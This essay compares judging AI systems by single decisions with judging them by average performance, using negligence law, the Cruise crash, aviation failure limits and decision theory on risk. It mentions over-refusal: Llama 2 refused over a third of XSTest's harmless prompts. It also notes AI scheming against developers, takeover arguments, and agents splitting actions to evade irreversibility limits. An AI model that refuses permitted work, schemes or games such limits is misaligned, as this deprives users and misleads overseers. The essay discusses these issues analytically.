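Another proposal, from *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, is to advance in smaller steps. People could start with AI systems that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, use them to help build systems that are reliable on 24-month tasks, and so on, so that no generation has to align something vastly more intelligent than itself. The plan depends on the first generation being trustworthy, and the post acknowledges that systems capable of such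 research may already be scheming, that is, secretly working against their developers.

Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on the unproven claim that an AI's behaviour will change when it gains real power, in ways that tests on weaker systems don't reveal. A commenter on Barak's post observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so new circumstances alone don't imply new behaviour. A real opportunity to take over differs from a change of location because it would give a system with hidden goals a reason to act on them. But Yudkowsky and Soares still need grounds for thinking that the system has such goals and that developers have failed to find them. Lawfare's review of their book calls its central thesis unproven. It remains an open question how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds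 a superhuman system.

The two possible mistakes are not equally serious. If developers trust Barak's premise and it is false, the result may be permanent. If they trust Yudkowsky and Soares and halt development needlessly, people lose the benefits of AI, including some saved lives, for as long as the halt lasts. This favours caution, but how strongly depends on probabilities that the two sides dispute.

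Both sides care what an AI would do in the decisive case. They disagree mostly about whether thousands of smaller cases are good evidence of that, and much less about what makes an AI acceptable. So the argument can support the single-case standard as the goal even if most of the useful evidence comes from ordinary decisions.

### The person who is harmed

Courts already apply something like the single-case standard to everyday accidents, so it doesn't depend on predictions about superintelligence. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care on the occasion when the claimant was hurt. Twenty years of careful driving are no defence to running a red light. The driver owed care to the person on the crossing, who gains nothing from the thousands of times the driver stopped. US federal courts also generally exclude character evidence offered to show how a person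 acted on a particular occasion.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. But its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers who investigated the crash for Cruise concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

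Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor collisions, because a stationary car blocks traffic. Shortly before the crash, Cruise had also reported that its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles. But a negligence claim would concern the decision to move the car with a person underneath it.

Judging a single decision still involves weighing risks. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a driver has had a collision but doesn't know what kind. Staying put would cause 500 dollars' worth of delay, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody is under the car and that moving it would do 5 million dollars' worth of harm. The expected harm from moving is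 5,000 dollars, ten times the burden of waiting, so moving is unreasonable even though it would be harmless 999 times out of 1,000. Hand's formula is an expected-loss calculation, but it applies to one decision and the information available at that moment, regardless of the driver's other trips.

Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company halted driverless operations across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The crash was not the only cause of these setbacks. California's regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, and the company later paid federal penalties of $1.5 million and $500,000 over crash reports that left out the dragging. The case is therefore weak evidence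 of how authorities would treat a company that made the same mistake and reported it fully.

The Cruise crash is better evidence of how much one decision can reveal about a policy. Cruise estimated that without the software change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver, so their record could easily have contained no such crash. At that rate, a fleet that drove a billion miles a year would have between 10 and 100 such crashes annually.

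Whether a setting is low-stakes depends on whose losses count. A defender of totals could describe the recall as a low-stakes correction that worked, since one bad decision led to a repair in every car. That is true of the fleet, but the repair came too late for the woman under the car.

Negligence law gives less support for using a single case to decide what should happen to the policy. Nobody drives for 40 years without a lapse of attention, yet a driver whose lapse injures someone may have to pay for it. The legal scholar Mark Grady has argued that courts hold people liable for such lapses even when nobody could reasonably have avoided every one. Most of these drivers pay through their insurers and go on driving. A decision can therefore be wrong, and the victim entitled to compensation, even if no better policy was available. To conclude that the policy is bad, an evaluator also needs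 a reason to expect the mistake to recur, as there was with Cruise, whose cars shared software.

The law doesn't treat a car as a person who can be negligent. Victims usually sue the manufacturer over a defective product, and a court may then compare the whole design with a safer alternative, which is closer to judging the policy than a single decision. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated cars, have proposed holding a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human one and making the manufacturer responsible when it falls short. Under their proposal, a car that was safer than human drivers overall could still be negligent on a particular street.

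### Whether any policy could pass

The obvious objection is that every useful policy sometimes fails. A language model that samples its words gives almost any sequence some probability, however tiny, so a developer can rarely promise that a given output is impossible. People can't meet such a standard either. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi attacked the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. He imagined someone living in New York who is offered two jobs, a tedious, badly paid one there and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash, so under the rule this person must choose the bad job in New York.

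Defenders of the single-case standard don't have to accept that rule. They can judge a decision by what the system could have known, because even a good decision can end badly. A surgeon who operates on a ruptured appendix makes the right decision even if the patient dies in surgery. Under this standard, it is wrong to delete a database without checking for a backup, but a careful deletion that fails because of an unforeseeable fault is acceptable.

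A more practical objection is that developers who fear one terrible answer will train their models to refuse too much. This has happened. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. One is how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, refused outright to answer more than a third of the set. Such refusals don't make anyone safer, and some withhold information that people need.

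Caution doesn't always have such large drawbacks. At their strict settings, the classifiers of Ziegler and colleagues rejected about a quarter of harmless story continuations, yet readers rated the filtered stories almost as highly as the unfiltered ones. Rejection did little harm because the system could write another sentence, but a substitute doesn't help someone who needs one particular answer. In more than 3,000 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal method for getting past an early version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, but that version refused too many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points, while cutting the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. That increase still means about 3,800 more refusals per million requests.

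An agent often has better options than refusing to take an irreversible action. It can save a copy first or ask the owner, much as the story generator could try another sentence. These steps add little work if such actions are rare. The standard is harder to apply when waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A hospital system that withholds an alert until the diagnosis is certain may let a patient with an ectopic pregnancy bleed to death, but one that sends an alert for every abdominal pain will lead some patients to have surgery they don't need.

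## The case for separate standards for reversible and irreversible decisions

Suppose a shop's AI agent sends a 20-euro refund to the wrong customer and later deletes the customer database. A few good decisions by the agent can make up for the refund, but the shop may never get the data back. People who favor separate standards therefore judge reversible decisions by their average result and set a limit on errors in irreversible ones.

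### When later gains can repair a loss

Many learning algorithms are "optimistic", meaning they try unfamiliar options in case they turn out well. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, points out that this makes sense only if later gains can offset early mistakes. He studies an agent that, for each input, can either abstain, which always earns 0, or follow its usual policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. A loss of 1,000 therefore takes at least 1,000 perfect decisions to offset. Plaut proposes that the agent act cautiously when an input looks unfamiliar. He has to assume that similar inputs lead to similar outcomes, but instructions that differ by one word, such as "delete the test database" and "delete the live database", can have very different outcomes.

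Some losses also end the process that would have made up for them. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings, shows how the risk of such losses accumulates. If each step has probability ε of entering a state with no way back, the chance of avoiding such a state for t steps is (1 − ε)^t. If ε is 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 37 percent after 1,000 steps and less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000. It falls towards zero over time whenever the risk per step stays above some fixed level greater than zero, however good the agent's average was until then.

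The mixed standard also has this problem, because a fixed limit on the risk per decision only delays the failure. Policy B, the more careful of the two policies compared earlier, gets 1 in 1,000 irreversible decisions wrong. Its chance of making at least one such error is about 10 percent over 100 decisions and 63 percent over 1,000. A useful limit therefore has to account for how many irreversible decisions the policy will make over its lifetime.

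*Metis AI* (2026) bases another argument on the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who in 1994 compared an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option. Anyone who commits now gives up the chance to decide later with more information. Suppose deleting an archive would save a company 100 euros in storage, but there is a 10 percent chance that the company will need it, and losing it would then cost 800 euros. Deleting it now has an expected gain of 20 euros. If the company will know in a month whether it needs the archive, it can spend 10 euros to store it until then and delete it only if nobody needs it. The expected gain is then 90 percent of 90 euros, or 81 euros.

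*Metis AI* concludes that maximising expected value is the wrong method for such decisions. The example doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because an agent that includes waiting among its options will get the right answer by comparing expected values.

The weight given to irreversible errors in a total score is often a guess, and developers may learn that it was too low only after such an error happens. If everyone knew how much harm each irreversible error did, a weighted total might be enough, and a separate limit would be hard to justify. Developers can also improve and measure routine accuracy much more easily than performance in rare cases, so if they have to raise a single score, they will be tempted to make up for irreversible errors with routine gains.

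A limit also avoids the odd results of giving irreversible errors infinite weight. Under the mixed standard, if two policies are both within the limit, the one with better routine performance ranks higher.

### Three measures applied to two policies

In the earlier example, over 100,000 decisions, Policy A is expected to make 1,998 routine errors and 10 irreversible ones, and Policy B is expected to make 4,995 routine errors and 0.1 irreversible ones. Suppose an irreversible error does as much harm as 100 routine ones. The total expected harm, counted in routine errors, is then 2,998 for A and 5,005 for B, so A does better on the total.

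Expected severity is the probability of a violation multiplied by the mean severity of violations. If every error counts as a violation, policy A has a 2.0 percent chance of one per decision and a mean severity of 1.49, which gives 0.030. Policy B has a 5.0 percent chance and a mean severity of 1.00, which gives 0.050. These figures are the expected losses divided by 100,000, so they rank the policies in the same order as the expected losses do. Separating frequency from severity helps an engineer see what to fix, but their product is still an average.

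If a company instead sets a hard limit of one error in 500 irreversible decisions, A fails and B passes, regardless of A's better routine work.

The conditional value at risk for the worst 0.1 percent of decisions is the average loss from the worst 100 of the 100,000 decisions. For A, these are 10 irreversible errors with a loss of 100 each and 90 routine errors with a loss of 1 each, so the average is 1,090 ÷ 100, or 10.9. For B, the expected total loss is 10 from irreversible errors and 99.9 from routine ones, so the average is about 1.1.

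| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2,998 | 5,005 | A |
| Expected severity per decision | 0.030 | 0.050 | A |
| Error rate on irreversible decisions (limit 0.2%) | 10% | 0.1% | B |
| Average loss in the worst 0.1% of decisions | 10.9 | 1.1 | B |

The last result depends on the chosen fraction. In the worst 5 percent of decisions, A's average loss is 0.6 and B's is 1.0, so A does better. Below about 3 percent, the ranking reverses. At 100 percent, the measure is the ordinary average.

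The result also depends on whether the "cases" are single decisions or whole deployments. In the earlier example, a single flaw, with a 10 percent chance of existing, spoils all 100 of A's irreversible decisions. Across many possible deployments, the worst 0.1 percent of decisions look the same as they would if errors were independent. The difference appears only when an evaluator ranks the deployments. The worst tenth contain about 15 or 16 irreversible errors each if errors are independent, but 100 each if they come from the shared flaw. Ranking deployments is therefore more informative for an AI system whose copies share their weaknesses.

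A company could use both policies. If it gave A the routine decisions and B the irreversible ones, the expected loss would be 1,998 + 10 = 2,008, lower than for either policy alone. Even if the company failed to recognise a third of the irreversible decisions and left them to A, the expected loss would be only about 2,340. This may be the best practical argument for the mixed standard, though somebody would have to classify the actions before the agent takes them.

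### Why the Princeton researchers leave safety out of their score

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University calculate an AI agent's overall reliability score as the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They report safety separately, as 1 minus the expected severity of violations. They call violations a "tail phenomenon" and give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent.

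Suppose safety were a fourth equal part of the overall score, and that agent scored 0.80 on each of the other three. Its safety score is 0.99, since the scale gives the worst violations a severity of 1, so its overall score would be 0.8475. An identical agent that never caused a catastrophe would score 0.85. The first agent could close this gap by raising its consistency from 0.80 to 0.81. Including safety would also raise the first agent's overall score, because 0.99 is higher than its other scores.

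A much larger severity weight would reduce this problem, but people would have to agree on how many inconsistent answers are as bad as one catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this by making safety a hard constraint.

Their safety score is still an average. They give low-severity violations a weight of 0.25, so an agent with such violations in 4 percent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with the most severe kind in 1 percent. They also report frequency and severity separately, so a developer could notice a change from the first pattern to the second. The constraint only requires a new version to be at least as safe as the old one, which may not have been safe enough. To address this, they suggest that organisations set minimum thresholds before an agent moves from a pilot into full use, with stricter requirements for destructive operations.

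### Severity classes in aviation

For decades, aircraft regulators have set limits on how often a failure may occur based on how severe it is. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft, sorts failures by their effects and gives each class a maximum average probability per flight hour.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
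|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity from minor lowers the permitted frequency of a failure by a factor of 100. The limit for catastrophic failures applies to each kind separately, so an aircraft with many possible kinds has a higher total risk.

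Engineers calculate these frequencies for an average flight across the whole fleet, and the FAA describes a catastrophic failure as acceptable only if nobody expects it to happen during the working life of all aircraft of that type. But the FAA limits how much manufacturers can average out a risk. Suppose a fault can cause a crash only during landing, with a probability of 5 in a billion per ten-hour flight. Averaged over ten hours, the risk would be 0.5 in a billion per hour, and the design would pass. The FAA instead divides the risk per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's length, so the figure stays at 5 in a billion and the design would not pass, even with the factor of three that the FAA may allow for uncertainty. The same principle would count against Policy A, whose irreversible errors are 0.01 percent of all its decisions but 10 percent of the decisions where such an error is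 possible.

Another rule, for single situations, is that no one failure may cause a catastrophe, even if the manufacturer calculates that the failure is improbable. The only exceptions are failures that any knowledgeable person would agree won't happen, and failures that are dangerous only in extremely rare conditions. Several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By this reasoning, a developer who uses a second copy of a language model to check the first hasn't added a proper backup, because a flaw in the model could cause both copies to fail together.

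Aviation is a weaker guide to setting a number for a language model, because the probabilities work best for parts with known failure rates. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, the FAA allows manufacturers to rely on "development assurance", a documented process for finding and removing design errors. The process must be more rigorous when a failure would be more severe.

### The UK's test for automated vehicles

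The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also combines two kinds of test, though it doesn't sort decisions by whether they can be reversed. Before authorising a self-driving vehicle, the government must find that the vehicle can travel safely and legally. The Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Ministers must assess safety using a statement of principles, which aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

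The second aim concerns totals, and ministers must report every year on how the whole self-driving fleet performs. The careful-and-competent test is closer to a judgement of conduct in particular situations. According to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, it comes from the legal benchmark for human drivers. After authorisation, a single traffic infraction is also enough to let the government change, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation without the company's consent. The government doesn't have to act, and an infraction may be trivial, so officials can judge the policy after one bad decision without having to condemn it.

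None of this is in use yet. Ministers can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement of principles. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026. Comments close on 9 September, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). ITS UK, a transport-technology industry body, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the government plans to present the final statement in 2027.

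The draft contains ten principles, such as responding to hazards, behaving predictably and driving only in conditions for which the manufacturer designed the vehicle, but no numerical target. In the consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government explains that a target such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions would require more data than small British trials can supply. Collision statistics would also arrive too late for the decision to authorise a vehicle. Examiners can test behaviour beforehand, and officials can use the same principles to judge a vehicle's conduct after a collision.

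The government expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the roads will become safer overall. This is plausible because human drivers are sometimes tired, distracted or drunk. But it depends on the tests including the situations in which automated vehicles make mistakes that people wouldn't. Annual monitoring could reveal that the tests missed some of these situations, but only after vehicles had made some of those mistakes on the road. One of the principles also rules out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users, such as cyclists, even if the roads become safer overall.

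### Where the numbers come from

Critics can object that any limit is arbitrary, and aviation's best-known limit partly is. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) rules for large aircraft, explains its origin. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly 10 percent caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system failures per ten million flight hours. To avoid adding up every risk on an aircraft, they assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's word, that it had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures. Dividing the allowance equally gave each failure a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

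If an aircraft had 300 such failures, all at the limit, the total would be three per ten million hours. The arbitrary step could therefore make the target wrong by a factor of three, but not meaningless. The FAA has kept the values, which date from the Concorde programme of the 1960s, because aircraft designed with them and with its other rules have proved acceptably safe in service. It also doesn't accept the number alone as proof if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

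A severity weight would be no less arbitrary. The objection is stronger for AI agents because their developers have no comparable accident record from which to derive a first number. The boundary between the classes is also a choice. Under the definition by Canonaco and colleagues, for example, a developer can move actions out of the stricter class by raising the recovery budget, without making those actions any safer.

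### Splitting and padding

Developers can also meet a per-action limit without reducing the risk by changing what counts as one action. Suppose a company allows at most a 0.1 percent chance of irreparable harm per action, and a data migration has a 1 percent chance. If the agent does the migration in 100 steps with a 0.01 percent chance each, every step meets the limit, but the total risk is still about 1 percent.

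Padding the irreversible class with harmless decisions has a similar effect. Policy A fails the limit with 10 errors in 100 irreversible decisions. If its developer adds 9,900 harmless emails to the class, on the grounds that nobody can unsend them, the error rate falls to 0.1 percent and A passes. The standard can also be evaded without anyone intending it, because an agent whose training penalises actions labelled irreversible may learn to reach the same result through smaller actions without the label.

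Aviation has a partial answer to splitting. The FAA warns that individually minor failures can be catastrophic in combination, and it expects manufacturers to assess the combinations. The equivalent for an AI agent is to set the limit for a whole task or period of use, and to compare the recovery budget with the cost of restoring everything to its state before the task. Ten steps that each cost 5 euros to undo may together cost 50 or more. Separating irreversible actions by severity, as aviation does, makes padding harder because sent emails and deleted databases are no longer in the same class. These measures don't help if the agent can divide its work between several tasks, or if no evaluator sees how the steps fit together.

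### When a strict limit does more harm

A limit on one kind of error can increase the total harm. If an irreversible error does only 100 times as much harm as a routine one, a company that chooses B because A fails the limit accepts an additional expected loss of 2,007. It also accepts about 303 extra routine errors for each irreversible one it avoids, as in the earlier break-even calculation. A limit therefore implies a minimum weight for irreversible errors relative to routine ones, and its defenders should be willing to say whether they accept that weight.

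The FAA allows for this problem in one of its rules. Some failures are latent, meaning nobody notices them until something else goes wrong. Manufacturers can normally comply by keeping the chance that such a failure is present below 1 in 1,000. But meeting that limit might require mechanics to do complicated work beside the runway between flights, and they might make new mistakes. The aircraft would then be safer if a proper maintenance facility did the work less often. In that case, the manufacturer may exceed the limit if it shows that meeting it is impractical and still keeps the time a failure could go unnoticed as short as it can.

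The UK government makes a similar argument against holding automated vehicles to a higher standard than careful and competent driving. It expects that a stricter requirement would delay the vehicles and the safety benefits they could bring. This argument depends on the vehicles being as safe as the government hopes. Some respondents to its earlier call for evidence thought the proposed standard was too low.

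Exceptions like the FAA's make a limit less harmful, but they also give developers a way to weaken it. If developers must justify each exception before deployment, with evidence that it will reduce total harm, they at least can't use it to excuse a failure afterwards. The limit also has to cover irreversible harm from waiting. Suppose an agent can stop an intruder from copying a hospital's patient records only by shutting down a server, which may destroy unsaved test results. A rule that always makes the agent wait for approval would protect the test results but let the intruder take the records.

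## Whether repetition justifies a risk, and what irreversible loss changes

People who judge a policy by its total performance often accept a risk because they expect the gains to outweigh the losses over many repetitions of the same choice. Economists have disagreed about this reasoning since 1963, when one described a bet that a colleague had turned down.

### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Paul Samuelson (1963) recalls offering his lunch companions a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One of them refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain. But he said he would take a hundred such bets, because the law of averages would then be on his side.

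One bet gains $50 on average and loses money half the time. A hundred bets gain $5,000 on average, and lose money overall only if the colleague wins 33 or fewer of them. The chance of that is 1 in 2,300, or about 0.04 percent, according to the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*

Samuelson thought his colleague was mistaken. A longer series makes an overall loss less likely, but it also raises the largest possible loss, here to $10,000. Samuelson assumed that a rational person maximises expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value to that person multiplied by its probability. He then proved that such a person should refuse the series if they would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to.

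Stefánsson's version of the proof works backwards from the last bet. Suppose the colleague has completed 99 bets. However much he has won or lost, he would rather not take the hundredth, so 99 bets are better for him than 100. Knowing he will stop at 99, he can apply the same reasoning to the 99th bet, and so on back to the first, which means he should take none.

Samuelson found the same mistake in the common belief that an insurer reduces its risk by insuring more ships. Insuring twice as many ships also doubles the company's largest possible loss, and its owners become safer mainly by sharing the risks among more people. He suggested that his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1, which would have the same 0.04 percent chance of an overall loss but could cost at most $100. An AI system that makes thousands of small refund decisions for a shop divides its stakes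 in this way, but an agent that makes a hundred risky changes to the shop's only customer database could destroy the whole database with any one of them.

### When a long series is worth accepting

The theorem's condition is very demanding. *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles* (Hammarlid, 2002) reports the financial economist Stephen Ross's result that only two kinds of utility function lead a person to refuse the same bets at every level of wealth. One is linear, so each additional dollar is worth as much as the last, and a person with this function would accept Samuelson's bet. The other is exponential, u(w) = −e^(−aw), where w is wealth and a measures caution.

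For an exponential utility function to reject Samuelson's bet, its risk-aversion coefficient a must be at least about 0.0048 per dollar. A person that cautious would also refuse an even chance of losing $145 or winning $1 billion. If we set their present utility at −1, losing $145 would lower it to about −2.01, while no prize could raise it above 0, so the bet's expected utility is slightly below −1. Few people are this cautious. Samuelson's colleague would probably have accepted the single bet if he had been much richer, in which case the theorem didn't apply to him.

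Samuelson saw this gap and warned in a footnote that someone who would take the single bet at a higher income might find a long series worth accepting, provided the penalty for losses at low incomes stayed finite. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, goes further and argues that accepting a series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual".

Whether repetition justifies a risk depends on whether the chance of a large loss shrinks faster than the harm from such a loss grows. Hammarlid gives a general test for this. For Samuelson's bet, the test implies that a long enough series becomes acceptable if the person always has some use for more money and the harm grows by less than about 62 percent with each further $100 lost.

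Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, reaches a less favourable conclusion about repetition. He studies people who become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer, a standard assumption in economics. In his main calculations, utility also falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. One such person needs at least $401 to accept Samuelson's bet once but $1,103 to accept it eleven times. Eleven losses would cost $1,100, so this person accepts the series only if the worst possible run would leave a few dollars. Anyone poor enough to refuse one bet would go bankrupt long before the end of an unlucky series of a hundred.

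Ross and Whelan make different assumptions about the worst outcomes, so they don't contradict each other. Repetition can make a risk acceptable if even a terrible run does limited harm, but not to somebody who regards ruin as unlimited harm and might be ruined along the way.

### A premise that a cautious person can reject

Stefánsson defends the colleague even if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every relevant level of wealth. The backward argument relies on a principle called Event-Wise Dominance. According to this principle, if exactly one of several events will happen, and you would prefer one option to another whichever event you learned had happened, then you should prefer that option now.

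A cautious person might reasonably make a combination of choices that Event-Wise Dominance doesn't allow. Suppose that in a lottery with 100 tickets, option A pays $3,500 if the winning ticket is between 2 and 34, and option B pays $2,400 if it is between 1 and 34. If you knew the winning ticket was between 1 and 34, you might choose B, because it would certainly pay. If you knew it was above 34, you wouldn't care, because neither option would pay. If you knew neither, you might reasonably choose A, because you would probably win nothing either way, and A offers a much larger prize with only one fewer winning ticket.

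The colleague can reply to Samuelson in the same way. He would rather not add a hundredth bet, whatever happens in the first 99. But that bet wins half the time, so he has some reason to include it when he chooses a whole series in advance. Stefánsson concludes that the backward argument relies on what it is meant to prove, since people who think risk aversion can be rational already have grounds to reject the principle.

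A drawback of rejecting it is that a person may refuse a bet considered alone but accept the same bet as part of all the bets they will ever face. Stefánsson acknowledges that a full defence of the colleague would also have to explain why he is justified in considering bets one at a time.

People choose differently when they expect repetition. *Adaptive Information Search and Decision Making over Single and Repeated Plays* (Wulff, Hills and Hertwig, 2012) reports an experiment in which some participants received the total of 100 draws from the option they chose, while others received one draw multiplied by 100. Those with 100 draws more often chose the riskier option, which had the higher expected value. This shows that the colleague's attitude is common, but doesn't establish whether it is rational.

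### The user's choice and the designer's

A developer who trains an AI system chooses for many cases at once, which Peirce's card player could only imagine doing. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) illustrates the difference with an automated rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team would certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it would have a 50 percent chance of saving three people and would otherwise save nobody.

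The expected number of survivors is 1.5 at Accident 2 and 1 at Accident 1. Thoma thinks many people would still choose Accident 1, and that doing so would be neither irrational nor immoral. For readers who disagree, she lowers the chance of saving three to 34 percent. Accident 2 still has a slightly higher expected number, 1.02, but it is hard to see what would be wrong with saving one person for certain.

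This kind of caution differs from ordinary caution about money. In a seminar talk with the same title, Thoma compares £100 for certain with an even chance of £300 or nothing. If the value of money is proportional to its square root, the certain £100 is worth 10 and the gamble is worth 8.66, because the first £100 matters more than the next £200. But the third life saved matters as much as the first, so diminishing value can't explain the choice of Accident 1. Thoma calls this preference "pure" risk aversion. Developers usually rule it out, often without discussing it, by training an agent to maximise the expected value of its objective.

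Suppose a designer must choose one rule for 100 such cases with independent outcomes. Always going to Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people. Always going to Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer of the rescues succeed. Thoma puts the chance of this below 0.5 percent. It is about 0.04 percent, the same as for Samuelson's bets, because each choice of Accident 2 either gains two lives or loses one compared with the safe choice. She argues that insisting on the safe rule would be unreasonable given these odds.

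Thoma makes the same point about a self-driving car that must either stay in its lane or change lanes. Staying carries a 0.3 percent chance of killing a pedestrian, and changing lanes carries a 0.1 percent chance of killing two people in another car. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. She puts the chance that staying in lane kills fewer than 250 people at under 0.1 percent. It is actually about 0.14 percent, which is still small enough for her argument.

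Thoma asks on whose behalf the artificial agent decides. A user faces one accident and may reasonably want to avoid the worst result, while a designer or regulator faces all of them and can be almost certain that the riskier rule will save more people. If designers adopt the users' caution, more people will almost certainly die, but if they don't, users will have to live with decisions they could reasonably have refused to make themselves. In a shorter essay, Thoma says the right choice isn't obvious and may depend on context.

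The designer's perspective seems right for a public rescue service, because one organisation answers for every case and, before an accident, anybody might turn out to be one of the three people or the one. It is less convincing for an agent that invests people's savings. Samuelson's owners became safer because they shared their losses, but a user who loses everything gets no share of the other users' profits, so the developer's reliable average is of little help to that user.

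### Proxies and tools

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, discusses how developers should put this choice into practice. It describes two kinds of agent. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, as a faithful personal representative would. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude to risk that its developer sets or limits, and users may choose from a small range of tools.

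Retirement funds already work like the tool model. In an example from the investment firm Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in a conservative portfolio from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14 percent along the way. An aggressive portfolio would have grown to about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44 percent. Customers can understand this choice without describing their general attitude to risk.

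Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards tools, partly because people's choices between hypothetical gambles are unreliable evidence of how they want to act in real situations. An AI that perfectly copied a reckless user could also endanger other people. But a developer who offers a tool still has to choose its default level of caution. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that when we don't know somebody's attitude to risk, we should act on the most cautious reasonable attitude. In her example, a driver with broken seatbelts should ask passengers before setting off, but needn't ask before repairing the seatbelts and arriving late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that excessive caution can also harm people by depriving them of a good chance of gaining something.

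They also point out that automation can change how much caution makes sense. Many people would refuse an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $750, but might accept a hundred such bets, because the average gain is $125 per bet and the chance of losing money overall is only about 7 percent. A person whose agent makes many such choices therefore has less reason to be cautious about each one, as long as the person can afford the losses along the way.

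### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Buchak has also developed a theory that permits pure risk aversion, called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst possible outcome, since a person is certain to do at least that well. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ, ordered from worst to best, the value of an option is:

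u(x₁) + Σ r(P(at least xᵢ)) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), summed from i = 2 to n

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's working example is r(p) = p², which gives a 50 percent chance a weight of 25 percent. With this function, an option's value equals the expected utility of the worse result from two independent tries.

A single attempt at Accident 2 is then worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, so the certain rescue of one person is better. Samuelson's single bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 dollars, so the colleague should refuse it. But over 100 independent rescues, always choosing Accident 2 is worth about 141 lives, compared with 100 for the safe rule. A person can therefore be consistently cautious in Buchak's sense and still agree with both the colleague and Thoma's designer.

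A designer who evaluates rescues in pairs will choose the safe rule, but one who evaluates them in threes will choose the risky one. Two attempts at Accident 2 are worth 1.875 lives, less than the 2 that the safe rule saves, but three are worth 3.09. The theory doesn't determine which grouping is right. For a deployed model, the natural answer is to group all the cases that a single design decision covers, but this assumes that somebody can add up the gains and losses across those cases.

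### When copies of a model fail together

Thoma's figures assume that the outcomes of the rescues are independent. Suppose instead that all the rescues in a series of 100 share some hidden condition, so the chance of success varies from one series to another but still averages 50 percent. The more this chance varies, the more strongly the outcomes within a series are correlated. The table uses the beta-binomial distribution to model this variation, along with Buchak's r(p) = p².

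| Correlation between rescues | Chance that the risky rule saves fewer than 100 people | Risk-weighted value of the risky rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | about 141 lives |
| 0.1 | about 17% | about 122 lives |
| 1/3 | about 34% | just under 100 lives |
| 1 | 50% | 75 lives |

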